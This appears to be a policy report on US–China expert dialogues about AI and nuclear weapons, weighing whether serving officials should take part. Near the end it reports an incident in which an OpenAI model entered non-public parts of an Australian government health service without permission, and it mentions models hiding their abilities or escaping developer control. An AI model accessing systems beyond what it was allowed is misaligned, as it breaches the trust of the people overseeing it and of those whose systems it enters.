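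Sullivan called Track 2 talks valuable in the same article, but he didn't connect them with the Lima statement and wrote that nothing could substitute for direct talks between governments. Like Brookings, he has an interest in his account, so a similar one from Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua's CISS, is more telling. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun places the agreement after the official talks of May 2024 and treats Track 2 as a supplementary channel that can eventually support such talks.

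The dialogue probably made some difference by giving each government a little more confidence about what the other would accept, but it is hard to believe that the statement depended on it. The claim would be much stronger if a negotiator, preferably a Chinese one, said that a report from the dialogue had changed their instructions or their estimate of the other side.

The statement was also relatively easy to agree on. Scharre called human control of nuclear weapons a low bar. Nover's (2024) *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that a Biden administration memo had already forbidden using AI to get around nuclear launch procedures the month before Lima, so the Americans gave up nothing by agreeing. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* acknowledges that the result was a declaration rather than a formal agreement. Both governments would have to give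 up more to limit what AI companies may build, so the Lima case is poor evidence that a similar dialogue could bring about such a limit.

### AI companies and Chinese experts in Geneva, 2023

In January 2024 the Financial Times revealed that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private organisation that mediates conflicts, arranged the meetings.

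The Western companies sent scientists and policy experts. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state institutions, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, an Italian summary of the report. The title is a little misleading. DailyAI noted that the large Chinese technology companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part. Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend.

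The organisers told officials in the White House and in the British and Chinese governments about the meetings beforehand, which fits the advice that Guest and colleagues published that same October. The public accounts describe only this advance notice, not any briefing on what the participants concluded.

One participant said that nobody could set international standards on AI safety without agreement "between this group of actors". That may be true of the Western companies. But the Chinese companies that would have had to follow such standards weren't there, and the state institutions would have had to persuade them afterwards. The companies' absence was probably a bigger obstacle than the absence of officials.

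The participants discussed technical cooperation and more spending on safety research. No text or agreement from the meetings is public, so their results cannot be compared with later policy. When the Financial Times asked about the talks, the Chinese embassy in London replied with a general sentence supporting discussion of AI governance.

### Weapons experts in Thailand, May 2024

In May 2024, a different group of Americans and Chinese met in Thailand in the same week that their governments held their first official talks on AI. Two American participants spoke to DefenseScoop beforehand for *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. One was Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and the other was a former senior official who asked for anonymity. The article names neither the convenor nor any of the Chinese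 participants.

The American team provides the best-documented example of briefing from outside the room. Before leaving, it met officials from the Pentagon's policy and emerging technology offices to discuss its plans, and it had arranged to meet them again afterwards to report the results. The anonymous participant also described a more casual version, in which former officials "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues, and hoped the same happened in China.

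The group was working on standards for testing AI weapons. In one exercise, an AI weapon from one imaginary country kills a pilot from another because of a faulty algorithm. The participants quickly saw that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the first country could show how carefully it had tested the weapon. The anonymous participant thought this had persuaded the Chinese side to move from broad principles to details. The draft standards also covered how a country should investigate such an accident itself, since neither military would let the other do it.

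The Americans hoped to finish the draft in Thailand, though they had not expected the meeting to settle everything. DefenseScoop does not report what the Pentagon thought of the result. The anonymous participant also said that without earlier Track 2 dialogues, AI would probably not have been on the list for the presidents' 2023 summit, because officials needed to feel comfortable with such a complicated topic before recommending it. This is plausible, and a former official is better placed than most people to judge it. But several dialogues were running at the time, and the White House had its own reasons to raise AI that year.

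The series may not have kept serving officials out. The anonymous participant remembered a "Chinese official" who suggested, perhaps as a joke, that a 75% safety level would be enough for a weapon, and then asked whether the cost would be one dead American. If he was a serving official, that session was Track 1.5, and his presence did not make the discussion bland. But "official" may be used loosely here, since DefenseScoop also applies it to the anonymous American, who had left government years before.

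The same participant assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect information on the Americans, and didn't mind, because the group wanted its ideas to reach the Chinese government and an intelligence report might get them there faster. That is a good reason not to mind when participants are explaining how to test a weapon safely, but it would be a poor one for a scientist who wanted to criticise her own government's rules.

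### China and Europe, 2024–2025

CISS also held four rounds of talks with European experts in 2024 and 2025, in partnership with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva. The participants came from think tanks, international organisations, technology companies and universities, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes China–Europe Track II Dialogue* (2026).

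The participants sorted the risks of military AI into categories, then worked through two scenarios. In the first, a military system that advises commanders mistakes a civilian ship for a threat, and the countries involved have no standard way to contact one another. The second concerns AI weapons in a land war and whether the designers, the operators or the people supervising them should answer for unintended harm. The participants recommended starting with technical problems, such as unreliable systems, and sharing information about serious incidents.

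The summary doesn't mention any briefing of governments, before or after, or any government's response. In it, the two convenors propose inviting representatives of defence, foreign policy and governance institutions as observers, so that the discussions match what policymakers need and have more effect on policy.

This recommendation is useful evidence because it comes from convenors who had tried four rounds and found the route into policy too weak, but it is only their opinion. They don't discuss whether participants would speak less freely in front of a defence official, and they had no round with observers to compare. CISS may have wanted officials for the reasons that Chinese hosts often do. The recommendation also leaves open how many European governments would send someone, which matters because an observer from one government could do little to inform the others.

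### Former officials as substitutes for serving ones

Former officials are useful to a convenor partly because they can guess what a government will accept. When a country refuses to sign a sentence, someone who has negotiated with China would wonder, as Sullivan did, who else the sentence might offend, whereas a scientist may think the country disagrees with it. Former officials also know which office handles a subject and when it is about to make a decision. Unlike serving officials, they don't have to repeat their government's position, and the convenor can choose them without asking a ministry to nominate someone.

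Their knowledge goes out of date, and in the United States they can suddenly lose access when the administration changes. Kahl spoke at the Brookings webinar ten days before the administration he had served in left office. Sullivan had said in Lima that he had no assurance the next administration would keep to the nuclear statement. A dialogue can survive such a change more easily than its members' contacts can. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had held 11 rounds by January 2025 and 14 by June 2026, so they continued to meet about every six months.

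For much of that time there were no official talks for them to inform. According to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), China raised AI when Trump and Xi met in October 2025, but the two sides didn't discuss it in depth and had not followed up by early May 2026. A well-connected former official could have told colleagues about the dialogue's ideas in those months, but nobody was negotiating with China about them. Xiao similarly thinks that experts are already discussing many of the newer AI risks in technical detail, and that the main obstacles are political.

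Former Chinese officials' access depends on their standing with the Communist Party and their old ministry, not on elections, and a foreign convenor can't easily judge that standing. The two delegations may therefore have unequal access to their governments, and an American election could suddenly make the difference large. A convenor can reduce this risk by recruiting Americans who served under presidents of both parties.

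Former officials may also defend the policies they made. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that his team would urge its successors to keep the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. At the Brookings webinar, Xiao said that new sanctions made the dialogue harder. If someone like Sullivan sat across from her, he would find it hard to consider whether the restrictions had been a mistake, even though his job no longer required him to defend them. People who hope to return to government also have reason to be cautious, since a leaked remark could count against them later. Convenors often invite former officials because they can speak freely, but some will be nearly as guarded as their successors.

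The biggest problem for dialogues on AI safety is a shortage of former officials with relevant experience. The meetings that have relied on former officials most successfully were about weapons, where retired generals and defence officials have decades of experience. The government bodies that test advanced AI models are only a few years old, so few people have worked in one and left. A convenor who wants someone who understands both model evaluation and how a ministry will react to the results may find that almost everyone qualified is still in office.

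## Two US–China dialogues that seated serving officials

From 2004 to 2019, serving American and Chinese officials joined professors, weapons scientists and retired generals in talks about nuclear weapons. Participants from both countries thought the talks became unusually frank after several years, but the dialogue never led to the official nuclear talks the Americans wanted. The Asia Society and the Chinese Communist Party's International Department have run a second Track 1.5 series since 2023, and its latest agenda includes AI. The officials taking part all seem to be from China.

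### Who attended the nuclear dialogue

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the Pentagon that works on weapons of mass destruction, paid for almost all of the nuclear dialogue. *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020) counts 22 meetings, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii, for which the agency paid about $5 million, or roughly $230,000 a meeting. The Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, organised the American side for most of those years. Its main Chinese partner was the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies, founded by military officers on leave or retired from active duty, according to *A Realistic Way Forward for the US-China Strategic Nuclear Relationship* (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro, 2018). Both convenors therefore already had close ties to their governments when they began inviting officials.

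The series started with only a few officials. Wheeler (2014) explains in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* that people first called it Track 2, and that "Track 1.5" became the better label as more officials came. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general who wrote a chapter of Roberts's volume, dates the change in Beijing to 2009. Attendance there grew from fewer than 30 people to more than 80. China sent serving officers, diplomats, officials from the Ministry of Commerce and nuclear scientists. The Americans included senior officials from the departments of Defense, State and Energy, as well as former commanders of US nuclear forces.

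Santoro and Gromoll (2020), in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*, recall that the officers who run China's nuclear missiles joined gradually. They stayed away at first, and from the late 2000s they sat against the back wall and rarely spoke. Later they moved to the table and presented papers, with retired officers doing so before serving ones.

Santoro helped organise the dialogue, Gromoll attended it while he worked at the State Department, and the Pentagon agency that funded the meetings also funded their assessment. Roberts, a Pentagon official for nuclear policy from 2009 to 2013, also took part. These ties are a reason to discount their praise for the dialogue somewhat, though they are also open about its failures.

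### Years of talking points

In the early meetings, the Chinese participants arrived with prepared statements, especially on Taiwan. Roberts remembers Americans reciting well-known national positions too. Santoro and Gromoll estimate that it took three to five years of meeting the same people before the Chinese would reveal which policies Beijing was reviewing or arguing about. Even then, both delegations recited their positions on Taiwan for a while before moving on.

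Everyone attended in a private capacity, and the organisers asked participants not to quote one another by name. American officials repeated that they were speaking privately when they presented a paper. But the organisers had consulted the State and Defense departments beforehand about what the American side should convey. The Chinese told Wheeler's American sources that they held coordination sessions before each meeting too. So some of what sounded like personal opinion was government policy that someone had agreed to deliver.

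This was hedging, but the Americans still saw value in it. Roberts lists reinforcing American messages about deterrence among the dialogue's successes. Such messages would be less useful to a scientist trying to judge an idea than to a diplomat trying to learn the other government's position.

Small groups and role-playing exercises made the Chinese participants more talkative. The two sides agreed that they could say more about a nuclear crisis if the exercise involved imaginary countries, or a pair such as India and Pakistan. In an exercise about the collapse of North Korea, the Chinese team avoided saying what China would do and asked what the Americans would recommend. Its members later explained in private that they were worried North Korea might find out that China had discussed its collapse with the United States. Excluding both governments' officials would have eased this worry only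 if the officials were the likely source of a leak.

### Whether officials made the talks less frank

The dialogue became franker in the same years that more officials joined it. Members of the Chinese delegation regularly disagreed with each other from the late 2000s, about when the missile officers began sitting along the wall. If silent military observers suppressed discussion as much as one might fear, their colleagues should have become more careful about contradicting each other in front of them.

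This is some evidence against excluding officials, but it isn't strong. The participants were also getting to know one another, and relations between the governments were fairly stable for much of the Obama administration. Either factor could have outweighed any harm the officials did. The published accounts don't attribute remarks to individuals, so a reader can't tell whether the officials spoke frankly or only the professors did.

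A Track 2 exchange without officials, held in Beijing in the autumn of 2019 after the last Track 1.5 round, offers a rough comparison. Academics and researchers from both countries attended. Santoro and Gromoll report that the Chinese academics made "concerted and coordinated comments" about American military activities in Asia, so they evidently still prepared their remarks without officials present. But relations were bad by then, and one meeting is not enough to judge what regular Track 2 meetings would have been like.

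### What the participants learned

The two sides took four or five years to reach a shared understanding of basic terms. The Chinese objected to the word "deterrence", for example, because to them it suggested blackmail, so they heard a threat when an American spoke of strengthening it.

Some of the later discoveries were more alarming. Chinese participants reasoned that destroying American satellites early in a conflict would de-escalate it, because American forces depend on satellites and would have to back off. The Americans replied that such an attack would be highly escalatory and could in some circumstances justify a nuclear response. The Chinese seemed not to believe them at first. This exchange is probably the best argument for the series, since such a misunderstanding could start a nuclear war. Current or recent American officials were also more credible than a professor would have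 been on how the United States might react.

Both sides occasionally went further than their governments would in public. In 2008 the Americans learned of a high-level review of whether China should keep, drop or add conditions to its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Members of the American delegation acknowledged as an "objective fact" that China could retaliate against the United States with nuclear weapons, but explained that no president could accept this openly because Congress and America's allies would object.

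The United States shared more information than it received, though it had already published most of what it shared. China publishes so little about its nuclear forces that even a small disclosure was valuable. Having officials on both sides didn't make the exchange equal, and a convenor shouldn't expect it to.

Fifteen years of contact with serving officers also failed to give the Americans a reliable warning of the most important change in China's nuclear policy. The Chinese participants told them that China would improve the quality of its forces and avoid a large increase in numbers. Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, writes that evidence of a "crash nuclear build-up" appeared during the pandemic. By early 2026 China had an estimated 600 warheads and was on course for 1,000 by 2030, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter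 2026 Bulletin* (2026). The Chinese participants may have known and kept quiet, or the Party's leaders may have changed course without telling them.

### Why official nuclear talks never followed

The Americans saw the dialogue mainly as preparation for Track 1 talks. Presidents Bush and Hu had agreed in 2006 to begin such talks, but the only result was a seminar at the Pentagon in 2008. China cancelled the follow-up after the United States announced an arms sale to Taiwan.

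Chinese participants gave several reasons for their government's reluctance. China had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, and it expected the Americans to use official talks to press for details about its arsenal. It also didn't want nuclear weapons to become the centre of the relationship, as they had been between the United States and the Soviet Union.

Over time the Chinese also began to argue that official talks were unnecessary because the Track 1.5 dialogue was going so well. The Americans tried to prevent this by reserving some information for official channels. China declined their offer of an official briefing on the 2010 US nuclear strategy, and Santoro and Gromoll think it was confident of getting the information elsewhere. It also declined an official technical briefing on THAAD, an American missile defence system whose deployment in South Korea it opposed, and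 then got a briefing on the same system at the dialogue. Governments have less reason to negotiate if they can hear from the other side's officials without committing themselves to anything.

The Chinese experts themselves wanted official talks. After Presidents Obama and Xi met in California in 2013, many said they would recommend accepting the American offer. Roberts writes that the Party then rejected the apparently unanimous advice of its experts. One Chinese participant complained that Beijing "was not listening to us". The government had considered the idea and refused, so more officials in the room would probably not have helped. Political will was lacking, as in the Israeli–Palestinian cases that Çuhadar studied.

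The meetings were also poorly connected to policymaking in Washington. Roberts finds that American policy had not adapted to what the meetings revealed about how China interpreted American assurances. Participants told Wheeler that nobody followed up properly between rounds, either to build on earlier discussions or to turn ideas into government action. Roberts does credit the dialogue with helping new officials learn the subject quickly and letting the Americans try out a few policy ideas. Both benefits are hard to link to a decision, and Santoro later concluded that nobody could establish the dialogue's real effect.

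### Why the American funding ended

China postponed the Beijing meeting planned for 2018. Yao attributes the postponement to US sanctions on the Chinese military's weapons development department and its head. No missile officers came to the 2019 meeting in Hawaii, and the Chinese participants were less senior than before. The American agency decided to stop funding the dialogue and formally ended it in March 2020.

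Roberts gives several reasons for the decision. The meetings were producing fewer new insights, and the agency wanted to spend the money on dialogues with allies. The Americans had also warned for years that they might abandon Track 1.5 if China kept refusing Track 1, and some officials thought they now had to carry out the threat. Yao adds that Chinese participants were finding it harder to get American visas, and that several had been harassed at American airports.

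Officials' involvement made the dialogue more vulnerable to all this. Sanctions on a military department matter less to a meeting that doesn't need its officers, and a foundation would have had little reason to cancel a dialogue to pressure China. A Track 2 series between the US National Academies and a group of Chinese scientists began in 1988 and was still running when Yao wrote in 2020. It also produced a bilingual glossary of nuclear terms, so a meeting of scientists could do some of the same work and survive the collapse in relations.

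### Shanghai, March 2024

Nuclear talks resumed in a smaller form in March 2024, when about half a dozen American scholars and former officials met Chinese scholars and analysts for two days at a Shanghai hotel. Several of the Chinese participants were former military officers. Dawn's *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan* (2024), a Reuters report, draws on interviews with two of the Americans, Santoro and Lyle Morris of the Asia Society. The Chinese participants did not respond to Reuters. The State Department knew about the meeting but did not take part.

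The Americans asked whether China might use or threaten to use nuclear weapons if it were losing a war over Taiwan. The Chinese replied that they were "absolutely convinced" they could win without nuclear weapons. A serving officer might not have been willing to discuss how such a war would go, particularly with foreigners and without instructions. But Roberts recalls substantive discussions of a war over Taiwan during the Track 1.5 years, so the absence of officials may have made little difference. The Chinese also did not say what China would do if it were losing.

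One Chinese participant cited studies suggesting that China's nuclear forces were still too vulnerable to a first strike to guarantee retaliation. This is probably the best candidate for a remark that an official would have avoided, because China relies on secrecy to protect a relatively small arsenal. The rest was close to government policy. The Chinese participants repeated the promise not to use nuclear weapons first, denied any interest in matching the American arsenal and gave no details of China's build-up.

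Without officials, the Americans also couldn't tell how far to trust the reassurances. A State Department spokesperson told Reuters that such meetings can't replace formal talks, because the Chinese government shares nuclear information with so few of its own people. But *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* (Kuramitsu, 2023) reports that the governments' meeting in November 2023 produced no specific result. By May 2024, China had not answered the proposals that the Americans made there.

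Santoro was preparing a private report on Shanghai for the American government. The Western convenors in the previous section also tried to reach officials this way. The series has apparently remained unofficial. Santoro discussed it at a Japanese research institute in January 2026, and JIIA's *CDAST Roundtable on U.S.-China Nuclear and Strategic Issues* (2026) describes it as a Track 2 dialogue.

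### The Asia Society's dialogue with the Communist Party

The Chinese Communist Party's International Department, which manages the party's relations with foreign political parties, held its first dialogue with the Asia Society by video in October 2023. *Urgent, key issues discussed in Dialogue* (Zhou, 2024) reports that about 30 people attended the second, in Beijing in June 2024. About 40 attended the third, on August 25, 2026, whose agenda included AI, trade and political trust.

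American officials are hard to identify among the participants in these dialogues. Feng (2026) writes in *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* that the meeting brought together officials, scholars and business representatives "from both countries", but the article's list of participants mentions officials only on the Chinese side and describes the Americans as figures from "strategic and business circles". The only American it names is John Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's board. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes the delegations similarly, but it summarises a Chinese state broadcaster's coverage and so isn't independent confirmation.

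It seems unlikely that a serving American official attended without any of these reports mentioning it, because Chinese state media would have had good reason to advertise that. The Chinese side was senior. Liu Haixing, the head of the International Department, addressed the meeting, and Wang Huning, one of China's top leaders, had received the American delegates the day before.

### When only one side sends officials

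A one-sided dialogue can still be useful to the Americans who attend, because they can raise their concerns directly with people who have power in China, which few private citizens can do. It also gives those concerns a route into the Chinese government, at least if the officials who attend work on AI. The reports don't specify which departments sent people, and the International Department doesn't regulate AI.

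Nothing comparable happens in Washington. American officials learn about the meeting only if participants brief them, and they may not trust an account from someone with business in China. If the Chinese officials offered to accept a limit on AI, no one on the American side could say whether the US government would accept it too.

The two sides are also likely to differ in how candid they are, because Chinese scholars would be speaking in front of their own government and the Americans in front of a foreign one. An American professor might find that easier than speaking in front of a US official, but an American executive who needs permission to do business in China would have a good reason to be polite.

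The hosts' public account also makes the American participants, who were private citizens, easy to mistake for government representatives. Feng's article repeats a report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, that "the US side" agreed both countries should build a constructive relationship of strategic stability, a phrase that echoed the theme Chinese officials had helped choose for the dialogue. Guest and colleagues warned that a dialogue can look like unauthorised diplomacy, and this kind of wording makes that accusation easier to believe.

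A convenor can reduce these problems by moving serving officials out of the discussion. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR) has held a security dialogue for former officials and experts. Afterwards, the Americans met serving Chinese officials, including some from the same International Department. IDAIS used a similar order in Beijing.

### What the public gets to read

Feng quotes the Party's description of the 2026 exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", and uses the same three adjectives for the 2024 meeting. According to Zhou, the Party's 2024 readout reported that both sides favoured peaceful coexistence, more communication and better management of risks. The 2026 reports say only that participants explored cooperation on AI. Global Times repeats a claim that earlier rounds had produced "concrete proposals", but doesn't describe any.

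Experts' meetings usually publish more than this. The scientists at IDAIS in Beijing named specific things that AI systems should never do. Pugwash (2019), a report on an arms control meeting in Shanghai, listed participants' ideas without attempting consensus. One idea was a joint promise by the five recognised nuclear powers to keep suspending nuclear tests. The text that NCUSCR (2025) published after its talks on the digital economy even recorded that the Chinese participants defended their country's limits on rare earth exports as a response to American restrictions.

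The Asia Society readouts were vague partly because a party department issued them, not only because officials attended. The nuclear dialogue had serving officials from both countries, and the Pacific Forum, a research institute, still published its own detailed reports on several rounds. If a convenor includes officials, it can avoid much of the vagueness by writing the public account itself and telling everyone beforehand that it will.

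### How far these cases apply to AI safety

Nuclear weapons are an unusually good subject for a dialogue with officials. Governments hold almost all the important information about them, so no Chinese professor could have replaced the missile officers. But companies know more about AI than ministries do, so an official would add less technical knowledge to a scientists' meeting on AI.

Officials may also have fewer established positions to repeat on AI than on nuclear weapons. China's policy on using nuclear weapons dates from the 1960s, whereas Brookings reports that its dialogue with Tsinghua could explore questions about AI before the governments had fully worked out their positions. Without an approved position to repeat, an official might be more willing to think aloud, but a cautious one might say nothing.

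A start as slow as the nuclear dialogue's would be a more serious problem for AI. The Chinese participants took three to five years to open up, or roughly four to seven meetings at the dialogue's average pace. AI companies release new systems every few months, so by the time an AI group spoke frankly, the systems it was discussing might no longer be in use. Scientists who already know each other's research could probably open up much sooner, and adding officials who change jobs every couple of years would slow them down.

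China's use of Track 1.5 dialogues as a substitute for official talks is less of a worry for AI, at least for now, because the two presidents agreed in May 2026 to resume government talks on the subject (CISS, *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?*, 2026). If those talks stall, a dialogue with officials on both sides could again give a reluctant government an excuse not to restart them.

The Asia Society's dialogue is a much weaker comparison, because it covers the whole US–China relationship and none of the reports mentions an AI scientist. It shows how a party department publicises a meeting with foreigners, but it offers little evidence of whether a researcher would admit in front of an official that her company's safety tests don't work.

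The arguments over missile defence suggest which AI topics would benefit most from having officials present. The Chinese asked detailed technical questions about the American system and the Americans explained its limits, but the Chinese remained distrustful because they worried about how the United States might later expand or use it. Scientists can settle some disputes about AI by experiment without officials, such as whether a test detects a model that is hiding its abilities. No experiment can show whether a rival government would enforce a red line on its own companies. As with missile defence, that depends on the government's intentions, and a scientist from that country could only guess at them.

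## Talks between governments in 2024 and 2026

Only officials can commit a government to a limit on AI, and they do so in Track 1 talks. Apart from meetings between their presidents, the United States and China are known to have held two rounds of talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. Independent scientists seem to have taken part in neither. The 2026 round has changed the choice facing a convenor, because scientists now have an official dialogue they can send their conclusions to.

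### Geneva, May 2024

The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led a delegation that included the ministries of science and industry, the economic planning commission, the Cyberspace Administration and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The foreign ministry's arms control department, which handles global negotiations on AI, did not lead. Geopolitechs took this as a sign that China saw the meeting mainly as part of managing its relationship with the United States, much as it had seen talks on climate change.

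The leaders of the American delegation were Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Both sides agreed that AI brings opportunities and risks and that the world needs to govern it, but they announced no joint statement or project. Geopolitechs called the meeting a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", though it described a calm conversation as a success in itself.

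Observers disagree about which side lacked technical people. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, say the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes technical expertise as "sorely lacking" in Geneva and blames the use of generalists from diplomacy and the National Security Council.

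The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Chhabra and Center specialised in technology policy, which made them technical compared with diplomats who manage relations with a region, but neither ran an organisation that tests AI models. The Chinese delegation included representatives of bodies that regulate AI. The mismatch was probably between technology policy officials and diplomats, and neither account mentions anyone on either side whose job was to evaluate advanced models.

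Outside experts might not have fixed this. The Geopolitechs article describes a similar divide at several expert discussions its author had attended in the preceding months. American experts wanted to know whether China took the catastrophic risks seriously, while most Chinese experts cared more about export controls and China's right to develop AI. Scientists who work on the same technical problems might have done better than these policy specialists, but some would have brought the same argument to Geneva.

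### Why no second round followed

The two governments later agreed to a second round but never held it. The Asia Society writes that neither the channel nor Center's position survived the change of American administration, primarily because the institutions running the channel had no technical capacity or authority over advanced models. Geopolitechs puts more weight on politics. After President Trump returned to office, his government was lukewarm about a dialogue on safety, and chips and computing power dominated its dealings with China on AI.

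Staffing can't be the full explanation, because President Biden stayed in office for eight months after the Geneva talks and his administration didn't hold a second round either. An agency with its own testers might have kept some contacts going through the transition, but it would still have needed White House permission to meet Chinese counterparts.

### The new dialogue

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the renewal to April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic helped selected organisations protect their systems, but none was Chinese, and its chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's direct request for access.

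Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing the following month. On May 19 China's foreign ministry announced that they had agreed to start a dialogue between governments. The White House made no matching announcement at the time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to talk about them with a competitor.

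Economic officials run this dialogue, which grew out of the trade negotiations that Bessent leads. The Asia Society notes that the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI and that Bessent's small staff would be stretched. His counterpart is He Lifeng, the vice premier who oversees finance and trade talks with the United States. They met in New York on the weekend of September 19 and 20, and China's commerce ministry called their exchange the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

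The leaders were better matched than in Geneva. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that export controls on chips also stayed out of the AI talks this time. But a finance minister and a vice premier are no more likely than diplomats to know how to test a model.

### The incident line

In New York, Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). China did not immediately say whether it accepted.

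It accepted within a week. After Xi's state visit to Washington, each government announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The two texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence" and promised the next exchange "by" November, while China promised it "in" November. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says the presidents finished their summit without a formal AI agreement, which is fair if "formal" means a text that both sides signed.

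EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of November 17, neither government had explained who would staff the line, what counted as an incident or what to do after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned that without shared criteria one side might mistake a technical failure for an attack.

A case from June 2026 shows how hard it will be to define which incidents call for an alert. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service without permission. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. The incident was not an attack, and the country affected was neither the United States nor China. But the Chinese government might well want to know that a model had entered a foreign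 government's system. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has published anything that would tell a duty officer in Washington whether to send an alert.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

On November 10, Bessent discussed his expectations for the next round with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which convenes unofficial dialogues. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19.

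The two governments have given different accounts of what the presidents agreed. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If they did, they went well beyond the Lima statement of 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for cooperation against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but doesn't mention military decisions. Until a Chinese official confirms Bessent's version, it seems best to treat it as the American understanding of what Xi accepted.

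Neither account mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue. The November round may have taken place during the presidents' visit, quietly on another day, or not at all. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Proposals to bring technical experts into the talks

Many commentators on the new dialogue want it to include more technical expertise, but not all of them want that expertise to come from independent scientists. MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts who already work for government agencies. They had heard a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of the seven or so most powerful people in the Party, and they advise the Americans to send someone with similar political influence as well as their engineers.

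They also want the talks to be a regular exchange of information rather than a negotiation, borrowing an idea from Matt Sheehan of Carnegie, who suggests "parallel" discussions and actions. Each side would explain how it tests for and reduces a particular risk, and neither would make its precautions depend on the other's. Scott Singer, who worked on Carnegie's study of China's AI safety association, and Christina Knight similarly propose that the talks cover a shared understanding of risk and best practices for reducing it. Scientists would be useful in such talks because nobody would need to bargain.

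The Asia Society would go further in bringing in people from outside government. It expects a mix of technical channels between expert bodies, oversight by diplomats and security officials, and small confidence-building measures. It also wants a way for AI companies to contribute, since small teams inside the leading laboratories have most of the expertise. It suggests that American officials get to know the Chinese scientists around the AI safety association, including IDAIS's Chinese founders, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. It will treat the inclusion of Zeng Yi, who joined IDAIS's Venice meeting remotely, as a clue to how China intends to approach the talks.

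The systematic channels that Xiao Qian proposes between specialists and ministries could bring scientists' knowledge into the talks without making them delegates.

### Objections to the proposals

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, thinks the talks should aim for agreements that constrain China's AI development, along with modest constraints on American capabilities. Scientists can't deliver such agreements, so the delegation would need people who can make concessions. Experts would be more useful later, in working out how to check compliance. MacCarthy and Schonander consider McGuire's goal too ambitious for now.

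Secrecy is a more practical obstacle. Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can properly assess a model's safety without access to it. The Asia Society warns that in Washington this can sound like a request for sensitive American technology. Secrecy may also make the people who know most the hardest to send. Since April 2024 the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons has worked with the national laboratories to test Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting. The Asia Society thinks biological and nuclear misuse could be easier to discuss than cyberattacks, but someone who ran those tests would need careful clearance before discussing them with a Chinese counterpart.

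Finding equivalent institutions is also difficult. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, is an agency, whereas China's AI safety association is a network that does no testing itself, though several of its members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on an American export blacklist since 2025. In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new head four days into the job over his earlier work at Anthropic. An American scientist who had worked for an AI laboratory could face similar suspicion as a delegate.

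Scientists who joined a delegation would also lose some of their independence. If Zeng attended the official talks on the foreign ministry's instructions and then went to an IDAIS meeting, the other scientists could no longer be sure whether he was speaking for himself or for the ministry. As governments recruit more scientists, convenors will have fewer they can treat as plainly unofficial.

### How an open channel changes the convenor's choice

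Scientists used to address their statements to governments in general, but they can now write for a particular dialogue with known leaders and at least a rough agenda. The incident line is an obvious subject. Scientists could propose that each government send an alert in certain cases, such as when a model escapes its developer's control or breaks into a system abroad. They could also list the technical details that would help the other side rule out an attack. An official who had heard them argue about the threshold for an alert could explain to the Treasury why the scientists hadn't set it lower.

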